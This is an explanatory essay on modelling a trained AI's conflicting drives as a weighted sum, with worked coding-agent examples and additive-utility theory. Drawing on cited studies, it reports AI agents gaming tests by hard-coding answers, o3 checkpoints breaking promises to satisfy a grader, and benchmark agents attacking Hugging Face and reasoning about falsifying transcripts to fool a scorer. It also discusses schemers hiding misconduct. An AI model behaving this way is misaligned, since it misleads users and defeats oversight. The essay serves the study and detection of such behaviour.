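# Weighted-sum utility models of conflicting drives in a trained AI model

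## What it means to model an AI's drives as a weighted sum

A weighted-sum utility model is a tool for predicting what an AI system will do when the things it has learned to favour conflict. The modeller scores each option on each of those things, multiplies every score by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts that the system will take the option with the highest total. Economists use the same arithmetic for people. Under the additive model, a shopper who values an apple at 5 and a hat at 7 values the pair at 12.

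The question comes up for language models because of how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning. A scoring process, called the grader, rates the model's outputs, and an algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a second AI model that judges answers, or both. Developers want the model to help its users, but a grader can only reward what it can measure, so the model may learn to favour whatever is measured, or a high score itself, as well as helping users.

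*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives a small example of the resulting conflict. A user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a snapshot saved during training) for an odd number, but metadata in the same prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint openly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript by hand, so it shows that such conflicts occur but gives little evidence of how often.

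### Three drives

A drive is a lasting tendency to favour options that have a particular feature or lead to a particular outcome. The word describes behaviour, not the mechanism inside the network.

Helpfulness is the one developers mean to instil: the system favours options that do the user good, given what the user asked for.

A proxy goal is something that accompanied reward in training, such as passing tests or sounding confident, and that the system came to pursue for its own sake. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, imagines an agent that learned to use a computer by playing thousands of video games, most of which showed a score on the screen. If someone adds a shiny score counter to its office chat program years later, the agent drifts from its work to raise the number, even if it knows that the number is no longer connected to its training.

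Reward-seeking is the pursuit of the score or reinforcement as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any system that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition also includes a system that pleases the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. While a grader is watching, such a system looks the same as one that pursues reward as an end.

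Proxy goals and reward-seeking are easy to confuse because both can lead a coding agent to cheat on its tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that games the reward through a learned habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker reasons about what the grader will reward, and may behave impeccably if the grader rewards good behaviour.

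These drives correspond roughly to categories that Carlsmith set out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), before researchers had much evidence from real systems. Suppose a training process rewards an agent for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith's "training saint" wants gold coins, the thing rewarded. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" wants gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things it encountered in training. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants the reward for the current stretch of activity. Carlsmith's main worry was a fourth type, the "schemer", which seeks reward in training to gain power later.

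Carlsmith mostly analysed pure types, while allowing that a real system might mix them. He hoped that his conclusions about a pure type would roughly apply to the matching part of a mixed system. For example, he thought the scheming part would push a mixed system toward hiding its motives in a test and the reward-seeking part would push against it, with some room for interactions between them. This is close to addition, since each part pushes in its own direction with its own strength.

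*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay of December 2025, gives a reason to expect a mixture of drives, based on how training selects behaviour. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a model that judges its answers. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests earns less than it could, because it would get more reward by also passing the erroneous tests and raising its score from the judge. An agent could earn the maximum by caring about reward directly, or by having a "kludge" of several motivations that, with the right weights, add up to the same behaviour.

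Some training pressures work against a mixture of drives. Carlsmith pointed out that a drive for gold things makes a coin-collecting agent lose reward whenever gold cupcakes are around, so training will tend to weaken that drive. The behavioral selection essay adds that a patchwork of narrow motivations does badly in each new training environment, while a general motivation like reward-seeking already applies there. But both arguments apply only to the extent that training is varied and relentless, and current training leaves plenty of behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Observers of current systems don't report models with a single drive either. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes misalignment that is still somewhat incoherent, though it increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and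 evaluation.

### Two ways to combine drives

An agent with several drives might combine them in more than one way. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways in his forecast accompanying the AI 2027 scenario. The forecast concerns Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the whole job of a research engineer.

In a weighted compromise, the agent cares about both goals at once, looks for ways to achieve both, and trades them off where they conflict. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who wants a family and a career and also wants to help strangers. This person gives 10% of their income to charity and spends dozens of hours a year choosing the charities.

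In an if-else compromise, the agent pursues one goal when some condition holds and another otherwise, without weighing them against each other. Kokotajlo's example is an agent that sees itself as a faithful follower of its written specification but has persuaded itself that the best way to follow it is usually to do whatever earns reinforcement. It pursues reinforcement in 95% of circumstances, but when the specification plainly forbids or requires something, as it does in the other 5%, the agent obeys even if that earns less reward. Similarly, a careerist might rarely think about humanity but would make large sacrifices if they came across a drowning child.

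A weighted sum of drives and an if-else rule can produce the same conduct for long stretches. The conduct differs when an agent could serve one drive with little loss to another. Kokotajlo describes a corporation that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck in front of it. If the corporation were weighing profit against relief, it would already be donating some of its profits to relief elsewhere, or planning for the next disaster nearby. It does neither, so the if-else description fits it better.

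Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Thomas and Eli, each estimated the probability that a given description would "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's goals.

| Description of Agent-3's goals | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
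| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or goals useful for almost anything | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The columns add up to well over 100% because several descriptions can be true together. An agent might balance two drives in all its coding work and switch to a third in conversation. Thomas and Eli rate the two kinds of compromise equally likely. Kokotajlo thinks the if-else kind is twice as likely to matter, and he warns that people favor the weighted picture out of habit because of the standard theory of rational agents. But he also notes that an agent that switches between goals can often serve all of them better by modifying itself to pursue a weighted combination.

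These are guesses, and the forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain. But all three had thought hard about the question, and they gave the weighted-sum model anything from a minority chance to a very good chance of being an important part of the truth. None gave it better odds than its rival.

### The formula

For an option x, the weighted-sum model reads

U(x) = w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + w3·u3(x) + ...

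Each u is a drive's score for the option, each w is that drive's weight, and each product is a term. The predicted choice is the option with the largest U. A weight is meaningful only if the unit of its score is specified. For example, a weight of 5 on the share of tests passed, from 0 to 1, is equivalent to a weight of 0.05 on the percentage passed.

U is the agent's utility, which here means only a number that summarises its choices, higher for the options it takes and lower for those it passes over, rather than usefulness or pleasure. The model can be correct even if no such number is stored in the network. The behavioral selection essay treats motivations similarly. It describes them as "voting" for actions, but uses them only to describe the system's inputs and outputs, without assuming that any part inside corresponds to a motivation.

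With a notion of utility this loose, any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can assign 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. Such a function predicts nothing. The weighted-sum model is informative because it rules some behaviour out. Besides additivity, which requires its own conditions, it makes two assumptions.

The first assumption of the weighted-sum model is that every drive counts in every situation. A drive can count everywhere and still rarely make a difference, because a term that is equal for all the options cancels out of the comparison. For example, an agent that always cares about passing erroneous tests will show it only where there are erroneous tests to pass. The behavioral selection essay calls such a motivation sparse. It contrasts this with a context-dependent motivation, which the agent has in only some settings and which therefore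 does not fit the weighted-sum model.

The second commitment is that the weights stay fixed. A new task or new information may change the options' scores, but if the weights must also change to fit the agent's behavior, the model has failed.

The main experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows the different roles of scores and weights. They trained copies of an o3 checkpoint on synthetic documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other copy's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

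In the formula, the documents changed the grader score that the agent expected from each option. The agent's choices followed that score far more strongly late in training than early, as would happen if the weight on reward had grown. Different weights at the two checkpoints are consistent with the weighted-sum model, since further training had made the later checkpoint a different system. This interpretation is limited because the documents also changed what the leadership supposedly wanted, so more than one term may have changed, and because these checkpoints had received no safety training. Explaining the percentages also requires some allowance for noise, since the formula alone predicts the same choice every time.

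The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the second commitment. It treats reward-seeking as a property of a system on a specified range of inputs, because a system might rely on rough notions of user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. If the behavior differs because chat contains no sign of a grader, the scores explain the difference. But if the system would ignore a grader in chat even when it knew about one, the weights are not fixed, and an if-else model may work better.

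### A coding agent with three options

A worked example makes the arithmetic concrete. A user asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the repair must face a suite of tests. The agent can do one of three things:

- A: write an honest partial fix and report what still fails.
- B: hard-code the answers that the tests expect, so that every test passes and the program remains broken.
- C: stop and ask the user for clarification.

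The weighted sum has one term for each drive. User benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10, represents helpfulness and has a weight of 1. The share of tests passed represents a proxy goal and has a weight of 5. The score the agent expects from the grader, from 0 to 1, represents reward-seeking and has a weight of 10. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Option | User benefit | Share of tests passed | Expected grader score | Total |
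|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest partial fix | 8 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 17.5 |
| B: hard-coded answers | 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 16.5 |
| C: ask for clarification | 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 8 |

For A the sum is 1×8 + 5×0.7 + 10×0.60 = 8 + 3.5 + 6 = 17.5. For B it is 2 + 5 + 9.5 = 16.5, and for C it is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. The model therefore predicts A, the honest fix, by one point. A leads B by 6 points on user benefit but trails it by 1.5 on tests and 3.5 on the grader.

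Such a small lead depends on the weights. If the first two weights stay fixed and the reward weight is r, A totals 11.5 + 0.60r and B totals 7 + 0.95r. The totals are equal when 0.35r = 4.5, or r is about 12.9. The agent writes the honest fix when r is below that value and hard-codes the answers when r is above it. Agents with r = 1 and r = 12 both choose A, so observing that choice shows only that r is below the threshold, given the other two weights.

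Option C scores below A on all three drives, so no set of positive weights can rank it first. If a real agent kept asking for clarification in this situation, the modeller would have to conclude that a score was wrong or that a drive was missing, perhaps an aversion to guessing.

A choice of B also doesn't show which drive produced it. An agent with weights 1, 5 and 15 hard-codes the answers (21.25 against 20.5), and so does an agent with weights 1, 25 and 0, which cares a lot about green ticks and not at all about the grader (27 against 25.5). If a stricter grader reads the code and B's expected score falls to 0.30, the first agent switches to the honest fix, while the second keeps cheating. This is why it matters to keep the terms separate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a May 2026 follow-up to the behavioral selection essay, makes the general point that motives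 producing the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour once the system is in use.

An if-else agent can look just like a weighted one in the original table. Suppose its rule is to take the option with the highest grader score unless the instructions expressly forbid hard-coding, in which case it takes the option that is best for the user. Without such an instruction it picks B, as does a weighted agent with a reward weight of 14 (20.3 for B, 19.9 for A). If the user benefit of A, the honest fix, rises from 8 to 9, the weighted agent's total for A rises to 20.9 and it switches to A. The if-else agent still picks B, and would do so even if the benefit rose to 10, because its rule considers user benefit only when the instructions expressly forbid hard-coding.

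## Choosing the drives and saying what each one is about

The coding example took its three drives as given, but a modeller of a real system has to choose them, and can include too few or too many. If a drive is missing, predictions will keep failing wherever that drive matters. If the modeller adds a drive for every surprise, the sum will fit any behaviour and predict nothing. A sensible rule is to give a drive its own term only if the modeller can describe a situation where that drive would change the choice, all else being equal.

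The candidate drives go beyond helpfulness, proxies and reward. Kokotajlo suggests that training could turn strategies that are useful almost everywhere into ends in themselves. Learning new things helps with most tasks, so an agent might come to value learning for its own sake. Repetition often means that an agent is stuck, so it might come to dislike repetition itself. A curiosity term would be worth including if the agent kept exploring even when doing so was worse for every other drive.

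### What each term scores

A name like "helpfulness" leaves open which feature of an option earns the points. The usual terms score quite different things.

| Term | What it scores | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Effects on the user | Whether the program works afterwards |
| Proxy goal | A feature of the work | The share of tests passed |
| Reward-seeking | The grading event | The number the grader records |
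| Honesty | The act itself | Whether the agent's report knowingly misleads |

Suppose the agent hard-codes the test answers and tells the user so. The user gains little, all the tests pass, and the honesty score doesn't drop. If the agent hard-codes the answers but reports a successful repair, the tests still pass but the honesty score drops. Without an honesty term in the model, it would be hard to explain why an agent was willing to do one and not the other.

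The modeller must also decide whether helpfulness is about what the user asked for, what the developers wrote in their specification, or what they meant by it. Kokotajlo treats the specification and the intention as separate hypotheses. A long specification will have consequences that its writers did not foresee, and the hundreds of people on a project may not all intend the same thing. Even a short rule such as "always be honest" doesn't specify whether true but misleading statements are allowed. Kokotajlo expects training to favour the looser reading if it makes other tasks easier to complete.

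Honesty is an example of what Kokotajlo calls a principle. Goals, in his usage, are mostly about consequences, while principles are about other properties of an action, such as whether it keeps a promise or whether a fully informed person would approve of it. He doesn't draw a sharp line between them. He grants that utility theory can represent both, but he complains that it encourages people to imagine agents that pursue long-term goals without any principles.

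The weighted sum can accommodate a principle if the term for it scores the agent's own act. For example, an agent might be able to stop other agents from telling three lies by telling one itself. A term that scores the agent's own act gives −1 for lying and 0 for staying honest, so honesty scores higher. A term that scores the number of lies in the world gives −1 for lying and −3 for staying honest, so the lie scores higher. Both terms could reasonably be called "honesty", and in most ordinary situations they rank the options the same way.

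### When there is no grader

Each term also has a domain, the set of situations and outcomes it scores. The domains of two drives may never have overlapped in training, which makes a common unit hard to find. A more immediate problem is that the formula needs a value for the reward term even when no grader is present, and in that case, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the approval that a reward-seeker was tracking is undefined.

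The modeller could enter zero, another constant, or the score a grader would have given. Kokotajlo gives a reason to consider the last option. A system might want to receive reinforcement, or it might instead want to do the kind of thing that training would have reinforced, whether or not training is still going on.

The coding agent shows how much depends on this. The version with weights of 1 on user benefit, 5 on tests and 15 on reward hard-codes the answers when a grader is present. Now suppose it knows that nobody will grade the work.

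| Reward score with no grader | A: honest partial fix | B: hard-coded answers | C: ask for clarification | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.5 | 7 | 6 | A |
| A constant of 0.5 | 19 | 14.5 | 13.5 | A |
| What a grader would have given | 20.5 | 21.25 | 9 | B |

Setting reward to zero or to the constant removes it from the choice, because either value adds the same amount to every option. The choice then depends on user benefit and tests, and the honest fix wins by 4.5 points. With the imagined grader, the agent hard-codes the answers as it did in training.

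Scoring ungraded work at zero is no longer equivalent to scoring it at another constant when the agent can choose whether a grader sees its work. Suppose the agent has written the honest fix and can either submit it for grading, with an expected score of 0.60, or hand it straight to the user. Submitting is worth 15×0.60 = 9 points. The agent prefers to submit if ungraded work scores zero, but avoids the grader if ungraded work scores 0.7, because handing the fix over is then worth 10.5 points. The score chosen for ungraded work is therefore an assumption about whether the system seeks out graders.

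The agent will often be unsure whether anyone is grading. Whether the reward drive scores ungraded situations as zero or as a constant, a probability p of grading shrinks B's advantage on reward from 5.25 points to 5.25p. The agent hard-codes the answers only if that exceeds A's 4.5-point lead on the other drives, which requires p to be above about 86%. With a reward weight of 30, p only has to be above about 43%, so a strong reward-seeker can behave as it did in training even when it thinks it probably isn't being graded. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a deployed system as a grader, which leaves fewer situations outside the reward drive's domain.

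The imagined grader also matters when the system can edit the code that scores it, a case Kokotajlo mentions briefly. An agent that wants the real score gains by rewriting the grader to award full marks. That edit doesn't help an agent that wants to act in the way training would have rewarded, unless training rewarded such edits.

The modeller can't work out which number is right by observing graded work, because all the candidates coincide whenever a grader is present. The modeller has to observe the system when it believes nobody is scoring, or else state the choice of number as an assumption.

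### Reward on this episode and beyond it

An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as one attempt at a coding task. A system that seeks reward only for its current episode, like Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker, needs a different score from one that seeks reward for a larger self, such as every copy that runs on the same network parameters.

Suppose the coding agent discovers a flaw that lets any program pass the test suite. Reporting the flaw raises the agent's own grade from 0.6 to 0.7. Keeping quiet leaves the flaw open for 20 later copies of the agent, each of which will gain 0.3 from it. If the utility term for grades counts only the current episode, reporting scores 0.1 higher. If the term also includes the copies' gains, keeping quiet scores 6.6 and reporting scores 0.7.

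In an isolated task the two scores rank the options identically, so even a long record of such tasks can't show which one the system has. The difference matters for safety. A system that cares only about the current grade is indifferent to being withdrawn by its developers next week, so it has no reason of its own to hide misconduct that today's grader ignores. A system that cares about its copies' grades has a reason to hide that misconduct and to help its copies hide theirs, which makes it similar in that respect to Carlsmith's schemer.

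A modeller who chooses the wider score also has to say what counts as part of the larger self. It could include later runs of the same network, the next version developers train from it, or every model with the same name.

### Ends and means

If an agent helps its user only because the grader rewards help, the reward term already includes the value of helping, and a separate helpfulness term would count it twice.

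Counting the same drive twice can change the prediction. Suppose an agent cares only about reward, with a weight of 10, and its grader gives 0.8 to an answer with a user benefit of 8 and 0.2 to an answer with a benefit of 2. The helpful answer leads by 8 − 2 = 6 points. A modeller notices how helpful the agent is and adds a helpfulness term with a weight of 1, which raises the lead in the model to 12. If training later gives the agent a liking for confident phrasing that favours the unhelpful answer by 9 points, the agent will prefer the unhelpful answer by 3 points, but the modeller will predict that it prefers the helpful one by 3.

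To find out whether helpfulness is only a means to a high score, the modeller can hold the grader's score fixed and vary the user's benefit. If the agent's choices change, it cares about the user apart from the score, and helpfulness belongs in the sum. If they don't, the agent was helping for the sake of the score. A drive's origin doesn't matter here. For example, curiosity that began as a way to earn reward deserves its own term once the agent gives up reward to pursue it.

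Reward can also be a means, as in a system that pleases its grader only to avoid modification. The utility function then has a term for the objective the system is protecting, and reward matters only by making that objective more likely. A simple reward term may predict such a system well while oversight lasts, but it will fail once the graders can no longer affect anything the system cares about. As Højmark and colleagues note, the system then has no reason to keep satisfying them.

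### Designing cases that separate the motives

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, as when an agent hard-codes test answers. As in the coding example, we can't tell from the act alone whether the agent wants the tests to pass or wants a high grade. The agent may even think it is being helpful, if it has concluded that the user wants the tests to pass by any means.

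Such questions often stay open after training because the candidate drives all led to the same behavior. Kokotajlo recounts an experiment with a small network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the top-right corner. Its behavior in training had been consistent with a drive for cheese or a drive for the corner, and the researchers had to move the cheese to find out which it had learned.

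A contrast case applies the same idea to the coding agent. The user explains that some of the tests are out of date, and the agent knows that the grader reads only the written summary. It has three options, each of which does best on exactly one drive:

| Option | User benefit | Share of tests passed | Expected grader score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program and fail the outdated tests | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
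| Hard-code the answers to every test | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Leave the code alone and polish the summary | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

After subtracting what all three options share, the repair is worth 7 times the weight on user benefit, hard-coding is worth half the weight on tests, and polishing the summary is worth half the weight on reward. An agent with weights of 1 on user benefit, 5 on tests and 15 on reward gets 7, 2.5 and 7.5, so it polishes the summary. An agent with weights of 1, 25 and 0 gets 7, 12.5 and 0, so it hard-codes the answers. Both agents hard-coded the answers in the original example, which made them indistinguishable. A single choice here shows only which advantage was worth the most to the agent, but choices across a series of cases with advantages of different sizes provide data for fitting the weights.

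The design works only if the agent believes what the modeller tells it about the grader. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models distrusted such set-ups. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Another thought the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. In both cases, a modeller who only counted choices would have recorded a low weight on reward. In its account of the study, OpenAI concludes that experiments of this kind sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

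### Evidence on what reward hackers are after

Højmark and colleagues avoided the problem by using their synthetic documents to change what the model believed. Besides the broken-promise test, they ran a close to ideal contrast case, in which the documents described preferences about coding style. In one set, users liked for-loops while the grader liked list comprehensions. These are two ways of writing the same operation in Python, and both can produce code that passes the same tests, so a drive to pass tests gives no reason to switch between them.

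The researchers measured how far the model's style moved toward each party's preference, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Between early and late checkpoints of o3's training, the model tended to move further toward the grader's preference when it conflicted with another party's, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, the shift changed comparatively little or not at all. This comparison rules out the explanation that training had made the model more eager to please everybody.

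They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a version of it deliberately trained to game its tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the test-gaming one. If the training had only taught a habit of hard-coding answers, documents about what a grader likes would not affect that habit. So at least in this model, training to game tests went together with a much stronger response to the grader itself.

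In the broken-promise test, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than either rate. Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a good substitute. On evaluations of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

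Some evidence comes from a break-in rather than a planned experiment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts to try to establish what the agents wanted.

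Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, by using one specified vulnerability. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without the vulnerability, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly.

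This amounted to an unplanned contrast case. An agent that wanted the flag for its own sake could have stopped once it had it. Instead, agents spent days looking for ways to make the scorer accept the flag as legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the agents were responding to their belief about the grader. In the cases METR saw where agents reasoned about falsifying their transcripts, the reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, never humans. This behavior fits a drive aimed at the scorer's verdict better than a drive aimed at the flag.

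METR also had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give more than one. Ninety-seven cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 cited credentials or shared infrastructure. The AI systems classified the scorer as the main motive in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%.

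These figures can't be read as weights. Information about a scorer, solutions and credentials are all useful for passing, so a modeller who turned each reason into a term would count one motive several times. METR adds that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. The classifying model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

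One reason on the list, wanting to help peers or the group, looks less like a means to something else. The classifier tagged 21 of the 100 agents with it, and some agents on the board ran experiments that could ruin their own task in order to learn something for the others. Their willingness seems to have depended on how much they stood to lose. One agent planned to tamper with the scoring process as a test, then dropped the plan because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed the likely benefit. Another had a large budget left but believed it was already disqualified, and it agreed to end its run for the group's benefit, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

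A small weight on helping peers and a larger weight on passing would produce both decisions. The peer term changes the agent's choice only when helping would barely reduce its own chance of passing. But almost all the agents were copies of the same research model, so a drive for reward beyond the current episode, including reward for copies, would also explain the sacrifice. Obedience would explain it too, since some agents treated the board's coordinators as authorities and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings. A contrast case could separate these explanations by letting an agent help copies whose results no grader will record, without a coordinator asking it to. An agent with a drive to help its peers would still have a reason to help, but an agent that wanted reward for its copies would not.

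## Checking whether the drives can be added

Adding the scores can give the wrong prediction even when the list of drives is complete and each score is well defined. For example, an agent might care about its grade only when it has also helped the user, and then no single reward term would be correct both when it has helped and when it hasn't. Economists and mathematical psychologists have worked out which patterns of choice an additive utility can reproduce. Their conditions refer only to choices, so a modeller can check them before estimating any weights.

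The modeller describes each option by its level on every drive, such as (high user benefit, low grader score). The agent's choices must form a consistent ranking, meaning that it can compare any two options and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The ranking has an additive utility if the modeller can assign a number to every level of every drive so that one option ranks above another exactly when its numbers have the larger sum. Each number is a term of the weighted sum and already includes the drive's weight. More than one set of numbers will work, since changing their common unit or shifting a drive's zero point doesn't change the ranking.

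### Preferential independence

If two options have the same level of one attribute, that level adds the same amount to both weighted sums, so changing it equally for both must leave their ranking as it was. This condition is preferential independence. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) calls it coordinate independence. For example, a coding agent might prefer a helpful repair with a poor grade to a useless repair with a good grade when both pass 70% of the tests. If its utility is additive, it must have the same preference when both pass all the tests.

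Now take an AI that prefers a high grade to a low one when it has served the user, but a low grade to a high one when it has cheated the user. Let H be the term for how it treated the user and R the term for its grade. The first preference requires

H(served) + R(high) > H(served) + R(low), so R(high) > R(low).

The second requires

H(cheated) + R(low) > H(cheated) + R(high), so R(low) > R(high).

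The reward term would have to both rise and fall as the grade improves, and no choice of weights can remove this contradiction.

The modeller could add a drive for accurate grading, which scores 1 when the grade fits the work and 0 when it doesn't. That would reproduce the choices, but the new drive's level follows from the levels of the other two, since a high grade for cheating can't be accurate. The standard theorems on additivity assume that every combination of levels is possible, so they no longer apply to the three drives together. The extra drive is worth adding only if it helps predict something new, for example that the agent will correct grading mistakes in other agents' work.

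### Three or more drives

Any additive utility satisfies preferential independence. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gérard Debreu proved that the reverse is nearly true when there are three or more drives. Wakker's slightly more general version of the theorem applies when at least three drives each affect some choice and the levels of every drive form a continuum. Under those conditions, a ranking has a continuous additive utility if and only if it is complete, transitive, preferentially independent and continuous. A ranking is continuous if a small enough change to either of two options never reverses a preference between them.

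If an agent has drives for user benefit, passing tests and a high grade, preferential independence requires that its trade-offs between any two of these not depend on the third. There are three pairs to check. For example, the agent's trade-offs between benefit and tests must not depend on the grade.

The continuum requirement is awkward for AI systems because many of their scores are pass or fail. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* relaxes it. Roughly, a drive is solvable if the modeller can adjust its level finely enough to make two options exactly equal. The classical results still hold when only three drives are solvable, or only two if the ranking also satisfies a stronger cancellation condition. A pass/fail score among several finely graded drives is therefore not a serious obstacle.

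These theorems don't help if every drive has only a few levels. As Wakker notes, the exact conditions for finite sets of options form an infinite list, with no simple way to test them. But a modeller with a finite record of choices can write each choice as an inequality between two sums and have a computer look for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. If there are none, no additive utility fits the record. Even when a computer finds a solution, the agent may still violate additivity on options it hasn't yet faced.

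Taken alone, continuity is a technical assumption that no observation could contradict. But Wakker gives an example in which a set of observations contradicts the conditions together without contradicting any one of them. So when an additive model fails, the cause may be the combination of assumptions rather than preferential independence.

### Two drives

With two drives, preferential independence is too weak to show that the drives can be added. If two options have the same level of one drive, they can differ only in the other, so the condition doesn't limit how the agent trades one drive against the other.

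The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey supplied the missing condition, double cancellation, in 1964. Let a, b and c be levels of one drive and x, y and z levels of the other. If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x).

To see why an additive utility requires this, write A and X for the two terms. The two assumptions become

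A(a) + X(y) ≥ A(b) + X(x)

A(b) + X(z) ≥ A(c) + X(y).

Adding the inequalities gives

A(a) + X(y) + A(b) + X(z) ≥ A(b) + X(x) + A(c) + X(y).

A(b) and X(y) appear on both sides. Removing them leaves A(a) + X(z) ≥ A(c) + X(x), which is the required conclusion.

An agent can satisfy preferential independence and still fail this test. The table shows one agent's ranking of nine outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

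| | Low grade | Medium grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user benefit | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Some user benefit | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Full user benefit | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so the agent always prefers a higher grade and more benefit to the user. It will accept a drop from some benefit to none if that raises its grade from low to medium (3 > 2), and a drop from full benefit to some if that raises its grade from medium to high (8 > 7). An additive agent that accepts both trades would also accept a drop from full benefit to none if that raised its grade from low to high. This agent refuses that trade (4 < 5), so no weighted sum of the two drives can reproduce its preferences.

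Wakker shows that, for two drives whose levels have no gaps, a complete, transitive, continuous and preferentially independent ranking has a continuous additive utility if and only if it satisfies the Thomsen condition. This condition is double cancellation with "exactly as good as" in place of "at least as good as".

With three levels of each drive, the modeller has one such test to run after checking preferential independence. Four levels give 16 tests and five give 100. A language model's choices vary from one run to the next, so a single reversal is weak evidence of a violation. Probabilistic versions of the theory, which Wakker credits Falmagne with introducing in 1976, help to separate real violations from noise.

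### A product that ranks options like a sum

Some utilities that look non-additive become additive after a change of scale. Suppose an agent's utility is the product U = h·r, where h is user benefit, r is the grade, and both are always positive.

| User benefit (h) | Grade (r) | h·r | log h + log r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.22 |

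The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the larger of two positive numbers has the larger logarithm. The last column therefore ranks the four options in the same order as the product does. In that column, raising the grade from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.48 whether user benefit is 8 or 2. The drives seem to interact only when we look at the product, where the same change adds 4.8 when user benefit is 8 but 1.2 when it is 2. Luce and Narens (1983) make the same point about classical physics, which conventionally represents such combinations as products although the sum of logarithms would work equally well.

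When outcomes are certain, the modeller should check whether any rescaling makes the utility additive, rather than whether a particular formula contains a product. No rescaling works for the table of nine outcomes.

The rescaling also requires positive scores. Any option with a grade of zero has a product of zero, so the agent is indifferent to user benefit among those options, which violates preferential independence. If h is +1 for serving the user and −1 for cheating, the product describes an AI that prefers a low grade after cheating.

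A product may also mean that the modeller has split one drive in two. If r is the probability that the user will accept a repair, and h is the benefit of an accepted repair, then h·r is just the expected benefit to the user.

### What changes when outcomes are uncertain

An agent often can't be sure what its options will lead to. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, it gives each outcome a utility and ranks options by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by how likely each outcome is.

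*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how probabilities fix the utility scale. The modeller gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between some outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7. The modeller can no longer replace this scale with its logarithm, because that would change the average utilities of gambles and so the predicted choices between them.

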